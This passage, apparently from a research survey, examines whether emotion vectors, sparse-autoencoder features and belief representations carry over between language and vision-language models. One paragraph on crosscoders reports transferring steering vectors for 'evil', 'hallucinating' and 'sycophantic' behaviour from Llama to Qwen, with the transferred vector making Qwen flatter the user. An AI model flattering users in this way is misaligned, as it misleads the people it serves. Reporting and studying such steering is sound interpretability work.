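To test whether a vector's effect comes from this small subspace, they split each of Qwen3-VL's AffectNet vectors into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it, and injected the parts separately. With neutral-face alignment, the vectors' average cosine with their inside parts was 0.77, which makes the outside part nearly two-thirds as long as the whole vector.

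| Injected into Qwen3-VL | Matched emotion | Other five (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | +4.96 | −1.43 |
| Inside part, original length | +5.14 | −1.47 |
| Outside part, original length | +0.68 | −0.14 |
| Inside part, scaled to length 1 | +5.39 | −1.62 |
| Outside part, scaled to length 1 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| Random direction outside, length 1 | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Another emotion's outside part, length 1 | +0.12 | +0.03 |

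The part of the emotion vector inside the subspace did slightly better alone than the whole vector. The part outside it still had a weak effect, which a random direction did not have, so some information about emotion lies outside the subspace.

It is less clear whether agreement between models explains why the part of each vector inside the consensus subspace works. Of the 21 sets of vectors used to build the consensus, seven came from Qwen3-VL and seven from its relative InternVL3.5. Averaging over seven sources also cancels the quirks of each one, which alone could produce a small subspace that holds most of the effect. Testing a subspace built only from unrelated models would separate the two explanations.

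The researchers' test on Gemma 3 comes closer to this. They left its 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions out of the consensus and used their activations on images only to fit a map from the template. The two versions' activations have 3,840 and 5,376 numbers, so a plain rotation was impossible, and they scaled the mapped vectors back to length 1. In the 12B model, Gemma's own vectors raised the matched emotion by 3.66, while the consensus vectors raised it by 3.35 with the ImageNet map and 3.59 with the neutral-face map. In the 27B model, the figures were 4.04, 3.16 and 3.47. Random vectors gave −0.03 and 0.39. The consensus vectors had 78% to 98% of the effect of Gemma's own vectors, although neither model had contributed emotion vectors to the consensus.

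The consensus vectors also steered Gemma better than vectors from any single model, even though they were less similar to Gemma's own vectors. With the neutral-face map into the 12B version, the consensus vectors had a cosine of 0.63 with Gemma's. The single-model vectors had cosines of 0.70 to 0.75 but raised the matched emotion less, by 2.66 to 2.90. The better steering may be due as much to averaging over sources as to averaging over models.

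### The source matters more than the model

The arrangement of the six emotions depended more on the choice of stories or pictures than on the choice of model. Xing and colleagues compared sets of vectors by representational similarity analysis (RSA), using rank correlation. The median correlation was 0.95 between different models given the same stories or pictures, and 0.66 within the same model given different ones.

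Much of the gap comes from RAF-DB. Within a model, the median score between RAF-DB and the other sources was 0.04, compared with 0.75 among the other sources. In all three models, disgust was closer to happiness and fear was closer to anger with RAF-DB, while with most other sources disgust was near anger and fear was near surprise. When the researchers searched RAF-DB for the 50 images that best matched Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, 46% were labeled "happiness" and 8% were labeled "disgust". Yet the three models' arrangements of the emotions from RAF-DB agreed with one another at 0.87 to 0.93.

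A "fear vector" therefore partly reflects how one dataset depicts fear. Two models given the same faces may agree because of what those faces have in common, as with text models given the same stories. Similarly, a vector that works when transferred to a second model might be carrying AffectNet's version of fear. The story vectors are the best evidence against this explanation, because they changed how the target model interpreted photographs that weren't used to make them.

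The researchers also found that, with neutral-face alignment, differences between emotions accounted for 33% of the variation among all the aligned vectors and differences between models for only 0.4%. The 0.4% is not good evidence that the models agree, because it counts only shifts that affect all six emotions alike, and centring had already removed nearly all of those. The remaining 67% includes differences between models that affect only some emotions, along with most of the differences between sources.

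### Six emotions and one kind of answer

Of the six emotions, only happiness is clearly pleasant, and four are unpleasant. A vector that mostly made a face seem unpleasant would raise "afraid" and lower "happy". It might also raise "angry", but averaging over the five competing emotions could hide that. The published averages therefore don't show how much of the transferred effect is specific to fear. Finer distinctions, such as guilt versus shame or grief versus disappointment, remain untested, as do emotions that only some cultures name.

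The transfer tests measured little besides the probabilities of the emotion words. The checks on gender and normal recognition used Qwen3-VL's own vectors, as did a test in which fear and anger vectors made the model more likely to call a scene dangerous. With the consensus vectors, Qwen3-VL also described wide eyes or furrowed brows to match the injected emotion in some continuations, but the researchers selected these examples. The tests do not establish whether a transferred fear vector changes the target model's choices.

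With InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL counted as one family, the study covers three unrelated families, and the largest model has 27 billion parameters.

### Emotion vectors in text models

Huang and colleagues had earlier transferred fear and happiness vectors between text models, with much less consistent results. With maps fitted on texts about another concept, Llama 2's fear vector raised the fear rating of Llama 3.1's text from 4.9 to 7.1 out of 10, but the other five transfers between models changed the rating by less than 0.3. For happiness, Llama 3.1's vector raised Qwen2's rating from 3.8 to 7.4, slightly more than Qwen2's own vector did, while Llama 2's vector left it almost unchanged at 3.9. The texts used to fit the maps may have been too narrow, since Xing and colleagues got consistent transfer using thousands of varied photographs. Huang and colleagues tested random maps only for other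 concepts, so the emotion results lack that control.

Studies that transferred broader contrasts between text models had results similar to or lower than the vision-language results. Sadeghi and Becker recovered 63% to 85% of the steering effect for sentiment, using directions partway between the best probe and the mean difference. Kim and Han's anchor method recovered less than half of the effect for anger versus joy.

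Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, finds a valence axis separately in each of several very different systems, so his result is a replication, though it resembles a transfer. For text, images and sounds, he averages the activations for each of nine emotion categories and takes the direction along which the averages vary most. For brain recordings, that direction barely beats chance at detecting valence (an AUC of 0.51), so he instead fits the axis on recordings labelled as pleasant or unpleasant. He then trains a sentiment classifier on labelled texts' scores along the text axis and applies it to the scores for images, sounds and brain recordings, where it reaches AUCs of 0.76 to 0.96. But the classifier has only two parameters, a slope and an offset, which can reverse the order of the scores but can't otherwise change it, so the AUC depends on the axis found in the receiving system.

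Radwan's steering results are more useful for judging transfers. Adding a model's own valence axis changed the text of Llama and Mistral models but not that of Qwen or Gemma models. In Qwen3-8B, removing the axis cut accuracy at classifying film reviews from 88% to 50%, so the axis matters for that task even though adding it doesn't steer the model's writing. Xing and colleagues did steer Qwen and Gemma models, but they used vectors for single emotions and measured the next word. If a valence axis transferred from another model failed to steer Qwen3-8B's writing, that would not be evidence against the map used to transfer it, because the model's own axis fails too.

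## Can features learned by sparse autoencoders be matched across models?

Sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels, so if the dictionaries of two models both contained a feature for fear, it would not be there because someone had chosen frightening stories as examples. But features are hard to match, even between two dictionaries learned from the same model.

### The two vectors of a feature

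Suppose a model's activation $h$ has $d$ numbers. A sparse autoencoder turns it into $m$ feature activations, where $m$ is usually several times larger than $d$, and rebuilds $h$ from them:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f(h) + b_d = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(h)\, d_i + b_d$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most of the $m$ values to zero. In the common TopK version, it keeps only the $k$ largest. Training reduces the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$. Some versions also penalise the sum of the feature activations so that few features are active at once.

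Each feature therefore has two vectors. Row $i$ of $W_e$ detects feature $i$ and works like a probe. The decoder vector $d_i$, column $i$ of $W_d$, is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation, and researchers can use it as a steering vector.

### Why a feature may have no partner

The features come in no particular order. If we swap features 12 and 9,000 along with their vectors, the autoencoder's output stays the same, so a shared number is not evidence that features in two dictionaries match.

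Two dictionaries can also divide the same material differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, model this using the similarity between the activations of feature $i$ in one dictionary and feature $j$ in another, averaged over inputs:

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

Suppose one dictionary has a single fear feature, while another has separate features for fear of animals and fear of illness, each accounting for half of the single feature's squared activation. The similarity between the single feature and each of the two is then $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71. With ten equal parts, it would be 0.32. A general feature can also stop firing wherever a more specific one is active, which researchers call absorption. For example, a pain feature might not fire on texts about headaches because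 a headache feature fires instead.

Comparing decoder vectors and comparing activations can lead to opposite conclusions about whether two features match. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or have orthogonal decoder vectors and always fire together, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. The two halves of a split fear feature are an example of the first case. The second could occur in texts where fear and darkness always appear together, because a fear feature in one dictionary would fire on the same tokens as a darkness feature in the other. Across models, only activations can be compared without a map, and comparing them on these texts wouldn't distinguish the fear feature from the darkness feature.

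Matching is also harder because the features an autoencoder learns depend partly on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights between runs. The runs had only 30% of their features in common. They conclude that the features an autoencoder learns are a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

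The features that fail to reappear may not matter much. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface forms. In a synthetic model, they showed that autoencoders can learn the same small subspace but divide it into different features. For instance, if fear takes up a plane rather than a single direction, two autoencoders can learn features along different axes of that plane. Their fear features would then not match one another, even though they span the same plane.

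Failing to match a feature between two models is weak evidence that one of them lacks the concept. The evidence would be stronger if features for that concept reliably matched across several autoencoder training runs on each model.

### Pairing features that fire together

The most direct method is to run two models on the same text and pair the features whose activations correlate. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) used this method to test whether the paired features relate to one another in similar ways in both models. They compared models that split text into the same tokens, including Pythia 70M with Pythia 160M, and Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B.

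In the main comparisons, they ran each pair of models on 22,500 to 30,000 tokens of web text. They matched each feature in one dictionary to the feature in the other with the highest correlation across tokens. Most of these pairs were poor, so they dropped pairs in which a feature's five strongest activations included punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens. They also removed cases in which several features had the same partner. About 20% of the pairs usually survived.

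Lan and colleagues then compared the decoder vectors of the surviving pairs using RSA, here with Euclidean distances, and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). SVCCA first reduces each set of vectors to the directions along which it varies most. It then finds one direction in each reduced space so that the positions of paired features along the two directions are as strongly correlated as possible. It repeats this for further directions and averages the correlations. The score is 1 if some linear map lines up the two reduced sets perfectly. That map may stretch the space, so SVCCA can be high even when the distances between features differ between the two sets.

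SVCCA and RSA often disagree. Between middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA only 0.20. Pairing the features at random brought both scores close to zero. So a linear map can align much of the space the paired features span, but which features are close together in one model only weakly predicts which are close together in the other.

### Two dozen emotion features

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features that share a subject. For each group, they asked GPT-4 for keywords and removed ambiguous ones by hand. A feature entered the "Emotions" group if its top five tokens included one of 49 words, such as "joy", "fear" or "pain". The table gives their results for layer 3 of Pythia 70M compared with layer 5 of Pythia 160M, and for layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B compared with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

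| Group | Pythia: features | Pythia: SVCCA (shuffled) | Pythia: RSA | Gemma: features | Gemma: SVCCA (shuffled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.46 | 35 | 0.60 (0.12) |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.18 | 36 | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.10 | 21 | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.22 | 51 | 0.30 (0.11) |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.09 | 105 | 0.54 (0.07) |
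| Time | 228 | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.10 | 228 | 0.46 (0.06) |

The emotion features have the highest SVCCA of these groups in Pythia and the second highest in Gemma. They also passed two tests against chance. In the first, the researchers kept the features in each group but shuffled the pairs 1,000 times, which gave the averages in brackets. Shuffled emotion pairs almost never scored as high as the real ones, so the agreement depends on which features are paired. In the second, the researchers replaced both groups with 24 randomly chosen features each. These also scored lower, so the agreement depends on which features are in the groups as well.

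Neither test shows that the models share emotion features in particular. Real emotion pairs have correlated activations and a word in common, while shuffled pairs and random groups mostly lack both. A fairer comparison would use an equally large group of well-correlated pairs about unrelated things. Lan and colleagues suggest this test but leave it to future work.

The group is also small and contains an odd mix of features. In Pythia 70M, four of the 24 features respond to "free", four to "pain" and three to "smile". Only 13 of the 49 keywords appear, and "fear", "grief", "shame" and "guilt" are not among them. "Free" often means "at no cost", and "kind", which also appears, is often part of "a kind of".

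Part of the RSA score could come from several features responding to the same word. The 24 features form 276 pairs, and in about 19 of these both features respond to the same word. If those 19 pairs were the closest in both models and the rest were in random order, the rank correlation would be about 0.19. The published score is 0.46, so something else must also contribute, but this could again be general knowledge of English words.

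The keyword filter favours features that detect particular words over features that detect concepts. Suppose both models have a feature for a character being afraid, which fires most strongly on "trembling" in one and "hid" in the other. Lan and colleagues' procedure would discard this pair because the features share no top word, even if their activations correlated well. If both fired most strongly on "trembling", the pair still would not count as emotional, because that word isn't on the list. Two features that detect the token "pain" regardless of its meaning would pass.

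Splitting causes a further loss, because the procedure removes features in the smaller model that share a best partner. The scores for subject groups were far lower when these features were left in. This may be because such pairs are mostly noise, as Lan and colleagues suspect, but the high emotion scores still describe only the features that don't share a best partner.

To help interpret the scores, Lan and colleagues also compared dictionaries from the trained Pythia 70M with those from a copy with random weights. Only 1% of pairs survived the filters, and those had very low scores, so the method responds to what a model has learned. They also compared dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starts. For Pythia 70M, the average SVCCA between matching layers was 0.38, using autoencoders with relatively little training. For a one-layer model trained on children's stories,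 it was 0.94. The quality of the autoencoders can therefore change a score as much as the choice of models.

### Carrying a whole dictionary

A researcher can avoid the search for partners by transferring model A's entire dictionary to model B. Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps (a matrix plus an offset) in both directions between models of the same family. To run A's autoencoder on B, they translate B's activation into A's space, apply the autoencoder, and translate the result back. All the translations are affine, so the whole procedure amounts to a new autoencoder for B:

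$$W_e' = W_e M_{B\to A}, \qquad b_e' = W_e\, b_{B\to A} + b_e$$

$$W_d' = M_{A\to B} W_d, \qquad b_d' = M_{A\to B}\, b_d + b_{A\to B}$$

These are the two rules for carrying a direction, with the probe rule applied to every detecting vector and the steering rule to every decoder vector. Feature 500 in B is the translated version of feature 500 in A, so the order of the features no longer matters.

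The transferred dictionary works worse than one trained on B. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, it left up to 42% of the variation in the larger model's activations unexplained. One reason is that the smaller model's activations have 2,304 dimensions and the larger model's have 3,584. The transferred features can detect and write along only 2,304 of these, so the method misses anything the larger model represents in the rest. The map is also imperfect. When Chen and colleagues fed translated activations from the first part of Gemma 2 2B into the rest of the 9B model, the prediction error was 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone.

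Even so, the transferred features are a useful starting point for training an autoencoder on the larger model. In the Pythia models, an autoencoder that started from them reached a given quality with 30% to 50% less computation than one that started from random weights, and its features changed less during training.

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-2 small and medium to study which features transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences to change the content but keep the structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version of a sentence and semantic if it fired on only some. To measure transfer, they multiplied each feature's activation by its direct effect on the score of the next token, and correlated these products between the two models. Structural features transferred fairly consistently,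 while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. Features for fear or pain would presumably count as semantic, so the average over the dictionary doesn't show how well they would transfer. Chen and colleagues tested no mental-state features and transferred features only between models of the same family.

### One dictionary for several models

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns a single dictionary for two models together. Leaving out the offsets, it computes

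$$f = \sigma\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(W_e^A h_A + W_e^B h_B)\big), \qquad \hat h_A = W_d^A f, \qquad \hat h_B = W_d^B f$$

Each feature $i$ has one activation but two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ for model A and $d_i^B$ for model B. If $d_i^A$ is long and $d_i^B$ is close to zero, the feature belongs mainly to A. Researchers measure this with the relative norm, $\lVert d_i^A\rVert / (\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert)$, which is 0.5 for an evenly shared feature and 1 for one that only A has.

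Until recently, researchers used crosscoders mainly to compare a model with its fine-tuned version. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied them to models from different companies. These models split text into tokens differently, so Jiralerspong and Bricken matched short stretches of tokens that spell out the same text. For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the training data was 100 million of these matches, half from web pages and half from chats.

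An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models' activations lowers the training error more than a feature that helps with only one of them. Even among the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama, the average relative norm was 0.89, where 1 would mean that a feature was exclusive to Llama. Finding a "shared" pain feature in a crosscoder would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that both models have the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model and let the two models share the rest. In an artificial test with known answers, this version found more of the concepts that only one model had than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive.

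To check that the shared features correspond, they transferred steering vectors for "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" behaviour from Llama to Qwen. For each vector, they found the shared features whose Llama decoder vectors were closest to it, then averaged those features' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by closeness. The crosscoder was trained without labels for these traits. No single feature had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the three vectors, yet the transferred sycophancy vector made Qwen flatter the user much as Llama had. The same method could transfer a fear or pain vector, but they did not try one.

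Averaging the two models' signals hides whether each model would have activated the feature on its own. Thasarathan and colleagues partly solved this in 2025 with universal sparse autoencoders, which they introduced for vision models. For each training batch, the method computes feature activations from one randomly chosen model and uses them to reconstruct the internal activations of all the models.

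In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) train a common dictionary of features for four language models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. In half of the training steps, the models jointly determine which features are active, and in the other half one model determines them for all. When each model was used alone, reconstruction preserved an average of 80% of the variation in its activations, compared with 83% for separate autoencoders and 76% for the universal method.

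In their comparison of SharedSAE with SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, SPARC's feature activations correlated better across models when features were selected jointly for all the models. When features were selected separately for each model, SharedSAE's correlated better, and the share of Gemma's variation that SPARC reconstructed fell from 63% to 25%. Some of SPARC's apparent agreement had come from forcing all the models to use the same features.

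Even when each model selects its features independently, agreement between the models is partly a result of training, because SharedSAE's training rewards features that can reconstruct one model's activations from another's. This is similar to training a probe in each model with the other models' activations as labels. Agreement can show that the information behind a feature is present in all four models, but not that four separately trained autoencoders would have found that feature.

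*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates four models into a common space and trains one autoencoder there, with 32 active features for each input. Two models given the same input shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as large for OLMo, a fifth model that was added later and not used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder evidently works for a new model, but OLMo first had to be translated into the common space, so the result reflects the quality of the translation as well as any similarity between the models. The two features that the researchers describe respond to numbers and nationalities. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a learned gate that sorts features into shared and private ones, much as Jiralerspong and Bricken do by hand.

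### Translating into labelled features

Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, keep one dictionary that already has labels and translate other models into it. Their reference is a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 or 65,000 features, which a language model has described in words. They pass 500,000 short texts through Gemma and through a new model, and keep each unit's strongest activation on each text. If the rows of $A_c$ hold the labelled features' activations and the rows of $A_s$ hold the new model's, they look for the matrix

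$$T = \arg\min_T \lVert A_s - A_c T^\top\rVert_F^2 \quad \text{with } TT^\top = I$$

This is an orthogonal map, which did better than the four alternatives tested. A query $q$ for a concept has a 1 for every relevant labelled feature and a 0 for the rest. The product $Tq$, scaled to a standard length, scores each unit of the new model by how well it fits the query, and also serves as a steering vector. For example, a query for chess led to units in Llama 3.1 8B that fire on descriptions of chess games.

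The method needs no texts about the concept, so it is useful for testing many mental-state concepts quickly. But $Tq$ can be computed for any query, even if the new model lacks the concept, so researchers still have to test the resulting vector. The query also depends on the labels, so if the features labelled "pain" in Gemma respond to something else, researchers will be searching for that instead in every new model.

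### Emotion spaces in Gemma and Llama

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built emotion spaces from features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each of 26 emotions, they collected up to ten words that people associate with it and took every feature that any of the words activated. They did this separately for English and Chinese.

The resulting groups are very broad. The English space in Gemma contains 8,249 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, about half, so it can hardly be specific to emotion. Fear alone accounts for 986. In both models, a three-dimensional projection of the features correlated with human ratings of valence and arousal. However, the projection method used the emotion labels, which already contain much of the information about valence.

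Steering gives better evidence that some of the features affect what the models write. Wu and colleagues selected a small subset of features for each emotion (45 for fear in Gemma) and combined their decoder vectors. Adding the combined vector made sentences about neutral words sound more like the chosen emotion, according to a separate classifier, and stronger steering had a larger effect in both models. They note that this doesn't imply sentience.

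The study did not match any feature in Gemma with one in Llama, so it counts as a replication. A crosscoder or a transferred dictionary could show whether Gemma's 45 fear features correspond to Llama's.

### Features labelled "pain"

Pain features have proved less reliable. Before looking for a pain direction, Tagliabue and colleagues checked whether they could use existing labelled features instead. They used dictionaries for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B (also the reference model in Atlas-Alignment). They made 15 comparisons between groups of sentences, such as those about physical pain and those about harmless bodily sensations. For each comparison, they listed the 50 features with the largest difference in activation, then kept the features that appeared in at least three lists.

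None of the 110 remaining features reliably tracked pain. Most responded to negative feeling in general, to injury or escape, or to someone talking about their emotions. One, labelled "the user is expressing a subjective emotional experience", appeared in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Of seven features labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one activated, and in no more than two comparisons. None of the seven activated when the researchers put "I am a human in pain" before the sentences.

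All three models completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain", so they had evidently identified the pain. Tagliabue and colleagues offer three explanations. Pain may be spread over many features with other labels, it may lie along a direction that the autoencoder doesn't separate cleanly, or the models may have no distinct representation of pain and combine several others instead. Tagliabue and colleagues later found a pain direction in these models, which makes the third explanation less likely if the direction really represents pain.

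This was a preliminary check of three models, and another dictionary for the same models might contain a better pain feature. The result also doesn't conflict with the four "pain" features that Lan and colleagues paired in the Pythia models. Those features only had to respond to the word, while Tagliabue and colleagues' sentences mostly describe painful situations indirectly.

Matching features between models by the label "pain" would mostly compare the labels. A researcher should first check that the features in each model activate on descriptions of painful situations that don't use the word, and that they don't activate on descriptions of fear or painless injuries. If several features together represent pain, she should then compare them as a group, since the other model may divide pain among its features differently.

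## Is belief represented in a way that carries over between models?

A text can be more or less frightening, so one direction can represent fear reasonably well. Belief is harder to represent this way because every belief belongs to someone and is about something. Probes for belief also differ in what they predict.

| What "belief" refers to | What a probe for it predicts | Probes carried between models |
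|---|---|---|
| What a character believes | Whether a statement is true as far as the character knows | None found |
| What the model treats as true | Whether a statement is true | Truthfulness, correct answers |
| How confident the model is | Whether the model can answer a question | Answerable questions, success on reasoning problems |

Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness probes and Armstrong and colleagues' correctness directions test what a model treats as true. Sadeghi and Becker's probe for whether a model can answer a question is closer to a measure of confidence, as is Usama and Chang's probe for whether a model will solve a problem. There is no reason to expect any of these to respond to what a character thinks. If a story says that a barista's pitcher contains almond milk, a truthfulness probe should score that statement the same way whether or not the barista knows it.

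The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) proposed four criteria for whether a truth direction counts as a model's own belief. The representation should track the truth (accuracy), be consistent across logically related statements (coherence), work across topics (uniformity) and affect what the model does (use). *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) found that large models do well on accuracy and use but only moderately on coherence, and that probes trained on varied data find consistent directions across topics. A model can meet all four criteria without sharing its truth direction with any other model.

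### What Noor thinks is in the pitcher

Psychologists test whether children understand other people's beliefs with false-belief stories, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. In these stories, a character puts an object somewhere, and someone moves it while the character is away. A child who understands belief expects the character to think the object is still where they left it. Language models can answer questions about these stories correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests by Ullman in which GPT-3.5 solved a standard story but failed altered versions of it.

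Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) therefore looked at activations. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each version with a statement about the pitcher and labelled the statement twice.

| Does Noor see the swap? | The pitcher contains… | True in the story | True according to Noor |
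|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

They trained linear probes for both labels on every attention head of Mistral 7B. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones.) Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true in the story. Most probes were no better than chance at predicting whether it was true according to Noor, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

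The result for Noor's belief is more impressive. In the table, knowing only what is in the pitcher, or only whether Noor saw the swap, predicts her belief half the time, which is no better than guessing. A linear probe can't combine these two clues by itself, so the model must already have combined them.

Zhu and colleagues call the other label the model's own belief. I think "what is true in the story" is a safer name, because a model can follow a story without treating any of it as true of the real world.

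They then steered the heads towards "true according to the character, false in the story" and asked what the character believed. The table shows how often the models chose the right answer.

| Model and steering | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
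| DeepSeek 7B, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B, random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek 7B, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The steering vector is the same for every story, so it carries no information about whether a particular character saw the change. In Mistral, it probably offset a bias towards the facts, so the model's answers came to reflect a distinction it already made. In DeepSeek, steering improved accuracy on false beliefs but reduced it on true ones, and the model got both versions of a story right no more often than with a random direction. The evidence that steering improved belief tracking therefore comes mostly from Mistral.

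Mistral's direction also helped on related tasks. It raised accuracy on false-belief stories from 30% to 40% when the question was what the character would do next. This is transfer between tasks within one model. The researchers trained new probes for DeepSeek.

### Other models, other wordings and video

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probing on 12 Pythia and Llama 2 models, using the residual stream instead of single heads. In all of them, probes could read the facts of the story from the first layers, but the character's belief only from the middle layers. Accuracy rose with model size and, especially in small models, with fine-tuning. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, which makes it less likely that the real probes had just memorised their examples.

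These probes were sensitive to wording. The researchers tried adding ten random tokens, adding a statement from another story, specifying that the question was about the end of the story, and stating the character's initial belief. Even changes that preserved the meaning could lower accuracy for the character's belief. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), reports that the probes were sensitive even to changes that should have helped. A belief probe that fails in a second model might therefore also have failed in the first one on a reworded prompt. Testing the first model on that prompt would help show whether the map between the models caused the failure.

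*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take both video and text. Its 1,296 clips show two agents moving between three rooms on a grid, where a closed door blocks an agent's view. In LLaVA-Next-Video, many attention heads from the middle layers to the last predicted whether a belief was right from an agent's point of view.

The steering results are harder to interpret. In LLaVA-Next-Video, steering raised the share of stories where the model got both the true-belief and false-belief versions right from 0.8% to 22%, but guessing would give about 25%. For Qwen2-VL, the published scores after steering are 60.4% for true beliefs, 97.4% for false beliefs and 31.2% for both. These scores can't all describe the same set of stories, because the first two imply that the model got both versions right for at least 57.8% of them.

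*Video-Only ToM* (2026) also found heads sensitive to such reasoning, but mainly in the middle layers. Heads in later layers were worse at separating right from wrong answers. Representations were coherent within each task but differed between tasks, which makes it less likely that a single "belief direction" accounts for all of a video model's belief reasoning.

### Why one direction can't hold a belief

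All these probes produce a yes-or-no output about a statement that the researchers supply. A direction can mark that a character is wrong, but it doesn't identify the character or the mistaken belief.

Adding more directions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model had one direction for each person and each drink, and represented a story by adding them up. Then "Bob thinks it's beer and Carla thinks it's coffee" would have the same representation as the reverse:

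$$v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{beer}} + v_{\text{Carla}} + v_{\text{coffee}} = v_{\text{Bob}} + v_{\text{coffee}} + v_{\text{Carla}} + v_{\text{beer}}$$

The model also needs some way to record which drink goes with which person. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how Llama 3 70B does this in simple stories. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains. The model, which has 80 layers, answers in four steps:

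1. It marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first. Prakash and colleagues call these marks ordering IDs.
2. At the word "beer", it stores copies of the marks for Bob and the bottle next to the mark for the beer (layers 33 to 38). This binds the three together.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their marks reach the last token. Attention heads there look back for a token with matching marks, find "beer", and bring back its mark, "first drink".
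4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model looks back again, this time for the token marked "first drink", and fetches the word "beer".

Each lookback relies on a match between a pointer $p$ at the later token and an address $a$ at the earlier one. An attention head multiplies them by two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and attends most strongly where the product is largest:

$$\text{attention} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q\,p)^\top (W_K\,a)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

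Here $d_k$ is the length of the vectors the head compares.

The best evidence comes from copying activations between two runs of the model, each on a different story. In one story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other, it is "tea", the first drink. If the researchers copy the last token's activation from the tea story into the coffee story after layer 56, the model answers "tea". If they copy it between layers 34 and 52, the model answers "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. The activation at that stage evidently encodes "the first drink", which the model then looks up in its current story.

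If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses a third lookback to update what Bob knows. It marks the sentence about who can see whom and later uses this mark to fetch information about Carla. Prakash and colleagues think it fetches Carla's ordering ID, but their stories have too few characters to settle this.

They found the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B by repeating the copying experiments within each model. They didn't look for the subspaces it uses in those two models, so there were no vectors to compare. Within Llama 3 70B, they compared the subspaces for their own stories with those for BigToM, the dataset with Noor's story. The last token encoded the position of the answer in both, but in substantially different subspaces. So the same mechanism can use different vectors even within one model.

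One limitation is that Prakash and colleagues' main stories contain no false beliefs. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't. The evidence on false beliefs comes from BigToM, where the researchers could repeat only some of the experiments, and they call those results preliminary.

### Where belief and reality separate

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts in which belief and reality conflict, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for small subspaces where replacing that part of one run's activation with the same part from another run changes the answer in a predictable way.

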